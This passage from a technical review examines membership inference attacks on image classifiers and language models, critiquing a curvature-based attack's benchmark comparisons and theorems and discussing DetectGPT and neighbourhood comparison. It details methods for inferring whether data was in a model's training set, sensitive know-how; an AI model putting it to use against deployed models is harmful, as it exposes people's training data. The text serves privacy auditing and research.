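Curvature with NLL beats LiRA's AUROC by 0.040 on ImageNet, 0.046 on CIFAR-100 and 0.071 on CIFAR-10. But LiRA did not have the highest AUROC among the baselines on any of these datasets. Curvature with NLL beats the best loss-based attack by only about 0.009, 0.026 and 0.015, respectively. That CIFAR-10 margin is about equal to the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.013 for both attacks.

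The mirror image accounts for part of the remaining lead. Ravikumar and colleagues used it for the curvature attack and LiRA but apparently not for the other baselines, whose results at low false positive rates are identical with and without it. With the original image alone, curvature with NLL has an AUROC of 0.758 on ImageNet, below the 0.765 of Sablayrolles and colleagues' attack, although its balanced accuracy is still higher. On CIFAR-10, its lead over Ye, Maddi and colleagues' attack falls to 0.003. It keeps a clear lead only on CIFAR-100, at 0.018.

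LR has a lower AUROC than LiRA on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10 its AUROC is also lower than that of the plain loss threshold. The claim that the curvature attack outperforms all earlier methods therefore depends on choosing NLL for AUROC and LR for low false positive rates.

The gap between the two versions also complicates the comparison with LiRA, because curvature with NLL differs from LiRA in both the quantity the attacker measures and the statistical test applied to it. Switching from LR to NLL, with the same kind of curvature score, raises AUROC by 0.052 on ImageNet, 0.033 on CIFAR-100 and 0.099 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, that is more than NLL's advantage over LiRA. One could separate the two effects by running LiRA's log-odds through whatever procedure the NLL code uses. If LiRA improved by a similar amount, the advantage in AUROC would come from the test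 and not from curvature.

### Detection at low false positive rates

The strongest evidence for the attack is its performance on CIFAR-100 at very low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LR detects 23.9% of members and LiRA 15.8%, a gap many times larger than the variation between seeds. At 0.01%, LR detects 17.2% and LiRA 6.6%. LR still leads when the attacks use only the original image and not its mirror image, detecting 21.1% of members at the 0.1% rate compared with LiRA's 15.5%.

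If one candidate in a hundred is a member and the attacker sets the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 71% of the records LR flags are members. The figure is 61% for LiRA and 46% for NLL. NLL is therefore a poor choice for identifying individual members in an audit, even though it has the highest AUROC in the table.

The results at a 0.01% false positive rate depend on very few images. If the non-members are the half of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images that the target did not train on, this rate allows only two or three false positives. LR's detection rate at this false positive rate had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points between seeds, or 3.1 without the mirror image. Ravikumar and colleagues report results at low false positive rates only for CIFAR-100. ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where LR's AUROC is below LiRA's, would be harder tests.

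They also argue that using curvature reduces the number of shadow models needed, because LR with 64 models performs about as well as LiRA did with 256 in Carlini et al. But the two results come from different papers and different target models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of shadow models. Even if an attacker could use 192 fewer shadow models this way, they would need extra queries to the target.

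### Targets with a different architecture

An attacker often doesn't know the target's architecture. Ravikumar and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-100, using ResNet18 shadow models to attack targets with four other architectures: a small Inception network, VGG11 (an older convolutional network), VGG11 with batch normalisation (which rescales values between layers), and ViT-B16 (a vision transformer).

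| Target | AUROC: NLL | AUROC: LR | AUROC: LiRA | TPR at 1% FPR: NLL | TPR at 1% FPR: LR | TPR at 1% FPR: LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.878 | 0.819 | 0.838 | 15.3% | 19.5% | 16.7% |
| VGG11 | 0.737 | 0.683 | 0.629 | 6.2% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| VGG11, batch normalisation | 0.878 | 0.762 | 0.706 | 15.6% | 22.8% | 3.2% |
| ViT-B16 | 0.581 | 0.540 | 0.546 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Curvature's lead is largest on the VGG networks. On the version with batch normalisation, LR detects seven times as many members as LiRA at a false positive rate of 1%. This may reflect LiRA's sensitivity to a mismatch between the target and shadow architectures rather than any special strength of curvature. If a VGG network is systematically less confident than a ResNet18, all its log-odds are lower than the shadow models' Gaussians predict. This lowers LiRA's score by a different amount for each image,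 because each has its own fitted means and variances, so the ranking changes.

A simpler attack that subtracts one reference value per image from the target's score would not have this problem, since a uniform shift changes every image's result by the same amount. The architecture test includes no such attack, so it doesn't show whether an auditor who doesn't know the target's architecture needs curvature or just a more robust loss-based test.

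None of the attacks did well against the vision transformer. Ravikumar and colleagues pretrained it on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, because vision transformers perform poorly when trained on CIFAR-100 alone. They attribute the low leakage to the pretraining. With an AUROC of 0.581 and at most 1.9% of members detected at a 1% false positive rate, the curvature-based attack has little practical value against this model. Since many image classifiers now start from a pretrained model, this one test may be a better guide to typical targets than the ResNet18 results.

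### The size of the training set

Ravikumar and colleagues also trained CIFAR-100 models on random subsets of increasing size. All the attacks weakened as the training set grew, as usually happens when overfitting falls. Curvature with NLL overtook the earlier attacks once the subset exceeded 10% of the data, about 5,000 images. Curvature with LR did so at 30% to 40%. One of the paper's theorems predicts such a threshold, but the experiment used only one dataset and can't separate the effect of the number of images from that of overfitting.

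In a second series, they selected the images with the lowest curvature. This time attacks became stronger as the subset grew. They expected this, because low-curvature images need little memorization and larger subsets include harder ones. More surprisingly, they report that models trained on these subsets leaked more than models trained on random subsets of the same size.

The code's README raises some doubt about this result. In it, Ravikumar and colleagues describe the selected subsets as the most memorized images by Feldman and Zhang's scores, which is nearly the opposite of the selection the paper describes. Memorized images would naturally leak more than random subsets, but leakage that grows with size fits the paper's description. The released lists of image indices should show which selection they used, and are worth checking before relying on this experiment as a reason to train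 on low-curvature images for privacy.

### What hidden parameters cost the attacker

To find out how much an attacker loses by having only query access, Ravikumar and colleagues repeated the attack with a curvature score computed from gradients.

| Dataset and test | AUROC, queries only | AUROC, with parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, NLL | 0.935 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100, LR | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10, NLL | 0.688 | 0.742 |
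| CIFAR-10, LR | 0.589 | 0.685 |

Hiding the parameters makes little difference to AUROC on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 the query-only attack with LR keeps less than half of the white-box attack's margin over chance. At low false positive rates on CIFAR-100, LR performs about equally well with and without the parameters, while NLL is much weaker without them. Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that NLL is more sensitive to estimation errors, although LR lost more AUROC on CIFAR-10.

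These gaps don't measure estimation error alone, because the white-box score estimates tr(H²) and the query-only score estimates tr(H). For a ReLU network such as ResNet18, the closed formula gives tr(H) exactly. Running the white-box attack with that value would show how much of each gap is due to lacking access to the parameters.

If the code draws separate vectors u and v, the query-only attack may work mainly through the spread of the scores, which grows with ‖H‖_F. Suppose IN and OUT scores are both normally distributed around zero, and the OUT scores are r times as spread out, with the same r for every image. The best test then accuses images whose scores are close to zero, and its AUROC is

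(2/π) arctan(r).

A ratio of 1.9 gives an AUROC of 0.69, the value NLL reaches on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 result would require a ratio of nearly 10. Scores that are almost useless for measuring an image's curvature could therefore still separate members from non-members. An auditor who suspects this can keep the ten individual terms and average their squares, which should measure the spread more reliably than their signed average does.

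### Eighty queries against two

Each iteration of the mixed difference takes four queries. The attack runs ten iterations on the image and ten on its mirror image, so it needs 80 queries to the target for each example. LiRA needs two, one for each image, a set-up that *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) also uses. Ravikumar and colleagues say their attack needs at least four times as many queries as LiRA, but that figure assumes a single iteration, and the settings behind their main results require 40 times as many.

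For an audit of 10,000 images, the curvature attack makes 800,000 queries to the target and LiRA makes 20,000. If the target is behind a commercial interface, fees and rate limits could determine which attack is feasible. The attacker must also score every image on the shadow models, which takes 5,120 evaluations per image with 64 models. These evaluations run on the attacker's own hardware, so they add computing time but no queries to the target.

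The curvature attack could use its 80 queries better by taking symmetric differences along 19 directions, which requires 39 queries per image, or 78 for the image and its mirror image. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example with nine equal eigenvalues, this would reduce the relative standard error of each image's trace estimate to 11%, from 590% for ten mixed differences with separate vectors.

LiRA could use more queries too. The models were trained on random crops and mirror images, so an attacker can query the target with many such versions and combine the results. Adding the mirror image alone raised LiRA's AUROC by 0.015 on ImageNet, 0.012 on CIFAR-100 and 0.017 on CIFAR-10. Going from 2 queries to 80 doubles the number a little more than five times, and if each doubling added as much as the mirror image did, LiRA would overtake curvature with NLL on all three datasets. The gains will probably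 shrink, because further crops increasingly resemble those already used, but somewhat smaller gains would still close most of the gap.

LR's lead at low false positive rates looks more likely to hold than its lead in AUROC. On CIFAR-100, the mirror image raised LiRA's detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate by only 0.3 percentage points, and five more gains of that size would leave most of the eight-point gap in place. A query-matched comparison, which nobody appears to have run, could therefore remove curvature's advantage in AUROC but preserve its advantage in identifying members with few false positives.

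A good comparison would give each attack 80 queries on the same target and use the same shadow models. One attack would apply LiRA to 80 crops and mirror images, and another would apply the curvature test to symmetric differences. A third could combine LiRA's score with curvature, since a symmetric-difference stencil already includes the loss at the unshifted image. The comparison would also include MERLIN, an attack by Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2021) that queries the target repeatedly with Gaussian noise added to the input. Ravikumar and colleagues mention MERLIN as related work but leave it out of their main comparison, although it's closer to their attack than any baseline they tested.

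### Stronger baselines for a new audit

Auditors now have better loss-based attacks than the 2024 comparison covered. RMIA, for example, tests whether the target model fits an example unusually well compared with other examples from the same population. For each of many random examples, it compares the case where the target example was in the training set with the case where the random example replaced it. The score is the share of comparisons that favor the target example by at least a chosen factor, γ.

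Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, developed a simpler attack called BASE. If L₀ is the target model's loss and L₁ to L_K are the losses of K shadow models on the same example, its score is

−L₀ − log[(1/K) Σ_k exp(−L_k)].

Because exp(−L) is the probability of the true class, this score is the log of the target's probability divided by the shadow models' average probability. An easy image with a probability of 0.99 in the target and an average of 0.95 in the shadow models scores 0.04. A hard image with 0.90 in the target and an average of 0.40 scores 0.81, even though the target's loss on it is higher. A uniform shift in the target's loss would not change how this attack ranks images, so it belongs in any test with mismatched architectures.

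Lassila and colleagues prove that BASE ranks examples exactly as RMIA does when γ = 1. BASE needs far fewer queries because it doesn't score the random comparison examples. They report that it matches or exceeds LiRA and RMIA with much less computation.

LiRA's performance depends strongly on the number of shadow models. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) shows that BASE and LiRA are opposite ends of one family of tests. BASE estimates a single centre for each example, while LiRA estimates two means and two variances. Across twelve combinations of dataset and model, the simpler tests generally did better at low false positive rates with 8 shadow models, and the more complex tests did better with 254. The order reversed at around 32 to 64 models.

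Ravikumar and colleagues' experiments fall in or near this range, with 52 shadow models on ImageNet and 64 on the CIFAR datasets. With fewer than 64 shadow models, LiRA's released code replaces each example's own variances with one shared by all examples, so it should use a shared variance on ImageNet and separate variances on CIFAR. Ravikumar and colleagues wrote their own version of LiRA, so an auditor comparing results needs to check whether that version makes the same switch.

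Brännvall proposes a replacement called BaVarIA, which moves gradually from a shared variance to a separate one as evidence accumulates. Leaving out a correction for differences between means, its variance estimate for an example is

(m s² + S)/(m + n),

where s² is the typical variance across all examples, S is the sum of squared deviations among the example's own n scores, and m is the number of observations that the shared value counts for. With m = 10, an example with 32 scores gets 76% of its variance estimate from its own data, and one with 16 scores gets 62%. One version of BaVarIA puts this variance into LiRA's Gaussian formula, and the other uses a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails allow for uncertainty in the fit.

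On average, the Gaussian version matched or beat LiRA with 16 or more shadow models, and the Student-t version had the highest AUROC overall. In Brännvall's CIFAR-100 plots, the improvement over LiRA was greatest near 64 shadow models, the number Ravikumar and colleagues used in their CIFAR comparison. BaVarIA also outperformed LiRA in 10 of the 12 combinations when the attacker had only OUT models and so couldn't observe how an image scores after a model trains on it.

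LiRA is still a strong baseline when many shadow models are available. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* found that it performed best on CIFAR-10 with 256 shadow models, ahead of RMIA and of Attack R, from Ye, Maddi and colleagues. In the 2024 comparison, which used 64 shadow models for the CIFAR datasets and 52 for ImageNet, Ye, Maddi and colleagues' attack had a higher AUROC than LiRA on all three datasets. This reversal is consistent with LiRA needing more shadow models to estimate variances well, but differences in the target models or the code could also explain it.

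*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) describes quantile regression as another way to set a separate threshold for each example. The attacker trains a model to predict a high quantile of the confidence score for each input, then classifies an example as a member if its score exceeds that quantile.

BaVarIA's variance estimate works with any single-number score that is roughly Gaussian, so it could improve the curvature attack as well. A fair test would therefore run both log-odds and curvature through the same BaVarIA code, so that only the measured quantity differs. Brännvall compares LiRA, RMIA and BaVarIA but includes no curvature score, and no other group appears to have published a replication of the curvature attack. No one seems to have tested it on models with the stronger measures against overfitting that weakened LiRA in the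 work of Jebreel and colleagues, either. A convenient first replication would add curvature to Brännvall's comparison, which already uses ResNet-18 targets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 64 shadow models.

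## Whether curvature reveals more than the loss itself

Ravikumar and colleagues offer three theorems as a theoretical reason for curvature to beat the loss. The attack's measured lead is small, and such a reason would make it easier to trust and to extend to other datasets.

### Three theorems about privacy and training-set size

The theorems compare training on m examples with training on the same examples minus one. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities and is zero when the distributions are identical. They assume that training is ε-differentially private, so removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε.

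According to the first theorem, the divergence between the two distributions of the model's output probability for the example is at most ε.

The second theorem is about curvature. It assumes that the curvature at the example is normally distributed over training runs, with the same standard deviation σ in both cases, and that the loss lies between 0 and L. With high probability, the divergence is then at most

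[Lm(1 − e^(−ε)) + c]² / 2σ².

Here c is the sum of L and several error terms, some of which also grow with m.

The third theorem assumes that both bounds are tight, meaning that the true divergences equal them. Curvature then outperforms the output probability once its bound exceeds ε, which happens when

m > (σ√(2ε) − c) / [L(1 − e^(−ε))].

### Why the size threshold does not follow

The curvature at a fixed example is a function of the trained model, and differential privacy protects every such function. Any range of curvature values corresponds to a set of models, and removing one training example changes the probability of that set by at most a factor of e^ε. The log ratio of the curvature's densities with and without that example therefore never exceeds ε, and neither does its average. Random probe directions don't change this bound, because they don't depend on the training data.

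The divergence for curvature is thus at most ε, the same limit as for the output probability, so the second theorem's bound can't be tight where it exceeds ε. The third theorem assumes that this bound is tight, but it applies only where the bound exceeds ε, so its assumption fails in every case it is meant to cover.

With ε = 1, L = 5, σ = 10 and m = 25,000, the second theorem allows a divergence of more than 31 million, while differential privacy allows at most 1. With the same values, the threshold in the third theorem is three training examples or fewer.

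The first theorem's bound is never tight for a positive ε, because the largest divergence that ε-differential privacy permits is ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46 at ε = 1. The curvature scores also can't satisfy ε-differential privacy if their two distributions are exactly normal with different means, because the ratio of the two densities is unbounded in the tails.

None of this proves that curvature can't beat confidence. Differential privacy sets the same limit for both scores and doesn't rank them below it.

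The proof of the second theorem also contains an algebraic error. For two normal distributions with means μ_in and μ_out and the same σ, the divergence is (μ_out − μ_in)²/2σ². Ravikumar and colleagues drop a cross term and get (μ_out² − μ_in²)/2σ². With means of 2 and 6 and σ = 2, the correct value is 2 and theirs is 4. They then replace μ_in² with zero and μ_out with an upper limit B. The bound still holds if both means lie between 0 and B, since they then differ by at most B. This is normally the case, because mean curvature is never negative for a ReLU network and training on an example usually lowers it. With smooth activation functions, the means can have opposite signs, and for means of −5 and 5 the incorrect formula gives a divergence of zero.

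The limit B also needs correcting, because the lemma behind it contains two errors. It omits the factor ½ from the second-order Taylor term, and it uses tr(H) as the average of α'Hα over random shifts α. The squared length of these shifts averages 1, so if they favour no direction, the correct average is tr(H)/n. Correcting both errors makes B larger by a factor of 2n, which is 6,144 for a CIFAR image, so the theorem still gives an upper limit, but a much looser one.

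### What the experiments support without the theorems

The measured attack results don't depend on any of these proofs. On CIFAR-100, curvature overtook the other attacks as the training set grew. But Ravikumar and colleagues apparently trained those models without differential privacy, so no finite ε applies to them. The predicted threshold grows without limit as ε increases, so the experiment can't confirm the theorem, and an auditor can't use the theorem to predict that curvature will outperform the other attacks on a larger dataset.

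They also trained private models at 14 values of ε from 1 to 50 and fitted the curve s(L(1 − e^(−ε)) + c)² to the attack's AUROC, with s, L and c as free constants. Only two of these constants are independent, because s can be absorbed into L and c. The curve is also almost flat from ε = 5 upwards, which covers ten of the 14 values. A good fit shows that AUROC levels off as privacy weakens, but it doesn't test the height of the bound or its dependence on m.

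### The argument that the loss is enough

An older result suggests that curvature shouldn't help at all. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derive the best possible membership test under one main assumption: training produces parameters θ with probability proportional to

exp(−(1/T) × the total loss on the training set),

where the temperature T sets how random training is. Adding an example z to the training set then multiplies the probability of θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), apart from a constant that rescales the total to one. If the attacker knows the other training examples, the log-odds that z is a member are therefore

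(τ − ℓ(θ, z))/T + the prior log-odds.

The threshold τ is roughly the typical loss on z in models that did not train on it. Estimating τ with shadow models and setting T = 1 gives the BASE attack, which needs only the target model's loss on z. Under this assumption, neither the weights nor the curvature would add information.

In practice the attacker doesn't know the other training examples and has to average over possible training sets, giving more weight to those that fit the target model well. Losses at other inputs can help with that weighting. The theorem therefore implies that the attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, but queries around z may still help.

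Data augmentation leaves more room. If training uses altered copies of each image, the exponent contains the average loss over those copies, so the best test should use that average too. For Gaussian noise with variance s² per pixel, the average is about

L(x) + ½s² tr(H),

and curvature becomes part of the optimal score. For the CIFAR models in the curvature experiments, which trained on random crops and mirror images instead, the same reasoning favours averaging the loss over those.

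### When parameters reveal more than the loss

In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) reject the assumption about θ. That assumption fits a training method that adds carefully scaled noise and shrinks its steps towards zero, whereas ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes steps of finite size. They model those finite steps near a minimum where the loss is quadratic, and assume that removing one record changes neither the Hessian nor the loss at the minimum. The optimal score then contains the loss plus four other terms, which can't be computed without the model's parameters.

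These terms use the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. Multiplying its inverse by the gradient on a record estimates how far training on that record moves the weights. One term measures the size of this movement, and another measures how well it aligns with the direction in which the remaining training data pushes the weights. The other two terms come from weight decay and hardly matter.

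Suri and colleagues built an attack from this score and tested it on small models:

| Dataset | AUROC: parameter attack | AUROC: LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR: parameter attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR: LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 0.703 | 0.644 | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.594 | 0.578 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.542 | 0.568 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The parameter attack needs no shadow models, but it requires every other training record and performs far worse without them. Suri and colleagues tested whether this knowledge explained its advantage by training the reference models for loss-based attacks on all the other records. On a smaller version of Purchase-100, the loss-based attacks reached AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.633, compared with 0.791 for the parameter attack. Access to the weights therefore seems to help beyond knowledge of the other records, at least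 for networks with a few dozen hidden units.

This undermines the claim that the loss is always enough, but it offers little support for input curvature. On the smaller Purchase-100 dataset, the size term alone had an AUROC of 0.591 and detected 0.09% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is no better than chance. The alignment term alone had an AUROC of 0.704, and the two terms together had 0.779. Queries around one input may reveal something about the size of a record's effect, because the input gradient and the weight gradients both depend on the same error signal passed back through the network. They can't reveal alignment with training records the outsider has never seen.

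### How much of curvature is confidence

For a ReLU classifier, the softmax formula for the trace splits exactly into two factors:

tr(H) = ½ (1 − Σ_i p_i²) Q.

Q is the average of ‖J_i − J_j‖² over all pairs of different classes, weighted by p_i p_j, where J_i is the gradient of logit i. It measures how strongly changes to the input move the logits relative to each other. Computing Q requires querying shifted inputs, but the first factor depends only on the probabilities at the image itself, so one query that returns all of them is enough to compute it.

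In the two-class case, Q is ‖s‖², the squared gradient of the log-odds. For a confident, correct prediction with log-odds φ,

log tr(H) ≈ −φ + log ‖s‖².

The first term is LiRA's score with its sign reversed. If ‖s‖ were the same in every shadow model, curvature would rank these predictions exactly as LiRA's score does, and the extra queries would provide no benefit.

Whether ‖s‖ helps depends on how training raises confidence. If training on an image doubles all its logits, raising φ from 3 to 6, the factor 1 − Σ p_i² falls 18-fold. But ‖s‖² quadruples, so curvature falls less than fivefold, and the larger logit gradients offset part of the signal from confidence. If training instead makes the logits less sensitive around the image, both factors fall, and curvature separates members from non-members better than confidence does.

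An attacker who measures both quantities can use ‖s‖ whether it is larger or smaller for members. Suppose φ alone separates members from non-members by one standard deviation (an AUROC of 0.76), and log ‖s‖² is independent of φ in each group. To raise the AUROC to 0.785, log ‖s‖² would have to separate the groups by half a standard deviation (an AUROC of 0.64 on its own). Published AUROCs for curvature can't show whether it does, because they combine the two factors.

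### Attacks that probe around an example

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman et al., 2020) describes MERLIN, an attack that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and counts how often the loss rises, ignoring the size of the loss. The idea is that training leaves members near a local minimum of the loss, so noise usually raises it, whereas for non-members it should rise and fall about equally often. Unlike attacks that query augmented copies of an image, MERLIN doesn't rely on the neighbouring points having been in the training set.

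At first this seems to contradict the finding that members lie in flat regions. But the count depends on the curvature relative to the gradient, and for a confident, correct prediction both shrink together as confidence grows. Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, the loss rises exactly when

Σ_j p_j (exp(a_j) − 1) > 0,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and a_j is the change in logit j minus the change in the true class's logit. Multiplying all the wrong classes' probabilities by the same number doesn't affect this condition. The count therefore doesn't depend on the model's confidence in the true class, only on the logit gradients and on how the remaining probability is divided. This makes MERLIN a useful test of whether the neighbourhood of an example reveals anything beyond the loss.

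With two classes, curvature gives MERLIN no signal inside a linear region. The only a_j, the change in the wrong class's logit relative to the true class's, is positive half the time, so the loss rises half the time for members and non-members alike. Any signal has to come from noise large enough to cross into other regions. With many classes, the loss can rise more than half the time even inside a linear region. If 99 equally likely wrong classes had independent changes a_j with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would rise about 69% of the time. In practice the changes are correlated because they all include the change in the true class's logit, which brings the share closer to 50%. With 100 noisy copies, the measured share has a standard error of about five percentage points, so detecting small differences between members and non-members takes many queries.

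*Membership Inference Attacks on DNNs using Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes another attack that uses Gaussian noise. The attack computes a likelihood ratio at the original input and at each noisy copy, and one version averages the ratios over a selected set of copies. When the noise is small, the loss at each copy is still mostly determined by the loss at the original input, so an improvement could come from averaging as easily as from curvature.

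Huang, Wang and Wang (2026) learn the perturbation in *Repromia* instead of drawing it at random. For image classifiers, their attack, ReproMIA, uses data with known membership to find a single pattern δ that, when added to every image, widens the gap between members' and non-members' scores. A small neural network then classifies each target as a member or non-member from its scores and label. They argue that the gradient is close to zero for members, so curvature dominates the loss change, and that curvature is larger for non-members.

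The two-class formula contradicts the first part of this argument. If δ changes the log-odds by u, the gradient term has size (1 − p)|u| and the curvature term is ½p(1 − p)u². Both terms shrink in proportion to 1 − p. The curvature term is larger only if |u| exceeds 2/p, and a second-order approximation is unreliable for a change that large.

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap between members' and non-members' largest Hessian eigenvalues. For members, the proof bounds the eigenvalue above by a constant times the loss. For non-members, it relies on 1 − Σ p_i², the confidence factor in the trace. The proof uses the same bounds on the logit gradients for both groups, so the whole gap comes from confidence. The proof supports the claim that members lie in flatter regions, but not that flatness contains information the probabilities lack. For a ten-class ReLU network, the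 bound is positive only if the test loss is more than nine times the training loss, and the required ratio is often far larger.

On image classifiers, ReproMIA's average AUROC was 0.54 percentage points higher than that of LDC-MIA, an earlier attack that adjusts for how difficult each image is. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ReproMIA detected 0.85 percentage points more members on average, though it detected fewer on STL-10. The target models were heavily overfitted. For example, the CIFAR-100 ResNet18 classified 100% of its training images correctly but only 37% of test images, and LDC-MIA already had an AUROC of 0.989 on that model. Huang and colleagues list LiRA as a baseline but don't include it in their tables of classification results.

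Two checks would clarify where this improvement comes from. The first runs the same attack with no perturbation and with random patterns of the same length as δ, training a new final classifier each time. The second queries both x + δ and x − δ. Apart from higher-order terms, half the difference between the two losses is the gradient's effect, and their average minus L(x) is the curvature's.

### An ablation that would isolate curvature

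To find out what curvature adds, an auditor can start from confidence and add one quantity at a time, using the same shadow models and the same statistical test throughout. For a target that returns all class probabilities, the comparison needs four sets of scores:

| Scores for each image | Queries to the target |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the true class | 1 |
| Log-odds and log(1 − Σ p_i²) | 1 |
| Log-odds, log(1 − Σ p_i²) and log Q | 2K + 1 for K symmetric differences |
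| Average log-odds over crops and mirror images | 2K + 1 |

If the second row improves on the first, the wrong classes' probabilities help, but that gain has nothing to do with the loss around the image. If the third row improves on the second, the gain comes from the logit gradients, the only part of curvature that a single query can't provide. The fourth row shows whether a loss-based attack would make better use of the same queries.

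With around 32 scores per group, three separate means and a full covariance matrix for each image would be hard to estimate. Sharing the covariance matrix across images should make the comparison more stable. LiRA does this with its variances when there are few shadow models.

Before querying the target, the auditor can run the first three rows on shadow models, treating each in turn as the target. For a ReLU network, the auditor can compute tr(H) exactly from the weights, so estimation noise can't hide an effect. If adding the exact log Q doesn't improve detection on the shadow models, a noisy estimate from queries is very unlikely to help against the real target.

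## Estimating curvature around text, where inputs cannot be shifted by a small step

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, but the numbers are only labels. Tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated, and there is no token between them. For a passage x, the shifted input x + hv therefore has no meaning, and neither does a finite difference built from it.

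The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone with the weights can shift embeddings by any amount, but the smallest change someone limited to text can make is to replace, add or delete one token. Such a change also has no exact opposite. If replacing "great" with "good" moves the embedding in one direction, no word lies exactly as far from "great" in the opposite direction.

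Instead of shifting the input, researchers use rewritten versions of the passage, called neighbours. A separate model generates them, and the outsider queries the target model for the probability of each one. The loss of a passage x is −log p(x), the sum over its tokens of −log p(token | earlier tokens).

### DetectGPT and the perturbation discrepancy

The best-known score of this kind had nothing to do with attacking a model. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, wanted to tell whether a given language model had written a passage. They expected small rewrites of a model's own text to be less probable under that model than the original, because the model had chosen the original wording. Rewrites of human text should be more probable about as often as less. Their score is the perturbation discrepancy:

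d(x) = log p(x) − the average of log p(x̃) over rewrites x̃.

Each rewrite began with masking random two-word spans until 15% of the words were hidden. T5, a model trained to fill gaps in text, then generated replacements.

The link to curvature takes three steps. Let f = log p, and suppose for now that x is a point in a continuous space. Hutchinson's estimator gives the trace of f's Hessian as the average of z'H_f z over random vectors z. The symmetric difference with a step of 1 replaces each term with f(x + z) + f(x − z) − 2f(x). If z and −z are equally likely, f(x + z) and f(x − z) have the same average, so

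−½ tr(H_f) ≈ f(x) − the average of f(x + z).

The right-hand side has the same form as d(x). Since the loss is −f, the discrepancy estimates half the trace of the loss's Hessian.

This derivation needs several assumptions that nobody can check from queries alone:

- **A latent semantic space.** Passages must correspond to points in a continuous space where short distances mean similar meanings, and log p must be smooth there. Mitchell and colleagues imagine T5 picking a nearby point and then turning it into words. Nobody constructs this space, so the trace has no known units or dimension.
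- **Symmetric perturbations with equal spread.** If rewrites drift in one direction on average, part of the gradient stays in the score. If they vary more in some directions than in others, the score gives those directions more weight and no longer estimates the plain trace.
- **A step of 1.** The formula ignores all higher derivatives over the whole distance between a passage and its rewrite. For an image, an auditor can halve h and see whether the estimate changes. For text, the closest equivalent is to replace fewer words.

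T5's replacements need not satisfy the symmetry condition. T5 writes fluent text, so its replacements probably lean towards common wording. If this drift lowers log p by 3 on average, it adds 3 to the discrepancy regardless of the curvature. A shift that is the same for every passage doesn't affect their ranking, but one that varies with topic or style can.

Mitchell and colleagues found that larger T5 models gave better detection and that filling the gaps with random tokens worked poorly. They take this as support for the semantic space. A simpler explanation for the second finding is that random tokens make any passage much less probable, whoever wrote it, which hides the smaller difference between human and machine text.

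### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model gives its own passage a log probability of −120 and four rewrites −131, −127, −134 and −128. The rewrites average −130, so the discrepancy is 10. A human passage has a log probability of −110, and its rewrites have −118, −103, −115 and −108. They average −111, so the discrepancy is 1. Under the assumptions above, the Hessian of the loss has a trace of about 20 around the machine passage and 2 around the human one. A test based on log probability alone would misclassify this pair, because the human passage is more probable.

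The rewrites of the human passage have a standard deviation of 6.8, so the discrepancy of 1, estimated from four rewrites, has a standard error of 3.4. With 100 rewrites, the standard error would be about 0.7. Much of this noise may come from the gradient, because the discrepancy is a one-sided difference and a rewrite has no mirror image to cancel its gradient term. This does less damage than it does for images because the step is large.

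In the experiments, detection improved until about 100 rewrites and then levelled off, so each passage takes 101 queries. Mitchell and colleagues also divided the discrepancy by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities, which typically raised AUROC by about 0.02. In the example, the divided score is 3.2 for the machine passage and 0.15 for the human one. Their printed algorithm divides by the square root of the standard deviation instead. The two versions can rank passages differently, so anyone reusing a published threshold should check which one the code computes.

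DetectGPT was tested on an earlier generation of models. Across five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, its average AUROC was 0.97 on news articles, 0.92 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.97 on short stories. The best earlier method that needed no training reached 0.87, 0.87 and 0.96. DetectGPT's accuracy fell when the probabilities came from a model other than the one that wrote the text.

### Why the sign is the opposite of the one for images

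An image classifier's training examples tend to lie where the loss is flat, but membership attacks on language models look for high curvature, where a passage's loss is well below that of its neighbours.

The difference arises because a classifier's loss scores a fixed label while the input changes. In a language model, the words are both the input and the thing to predict. If a rewrite replaces the word w with w̃, the loss changes by

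log [p(w | earlier words) / p(w̃ | earlier words)] + the change in loss on all later words.

The first term compares two predictions made from the unchanged text. If a model has memorized a passage and gives the next word a probability of 0.9 and its replacement 0.02, the first term is 3.8. For an unfamiliar passage with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, it is 1.1. The first term therefore measures confidence in the original wording, and only the second term reflects how sensitive the model is to its input. This is why the two-class formula for images, in which high confidence means low curvature, doesn't apply to text.

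### Neighbourhood comparison

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, turned the same quantity into a membership test. They classify a passage as a member if

L(x) − (1/n) Σ L(x̃_i) < γ,

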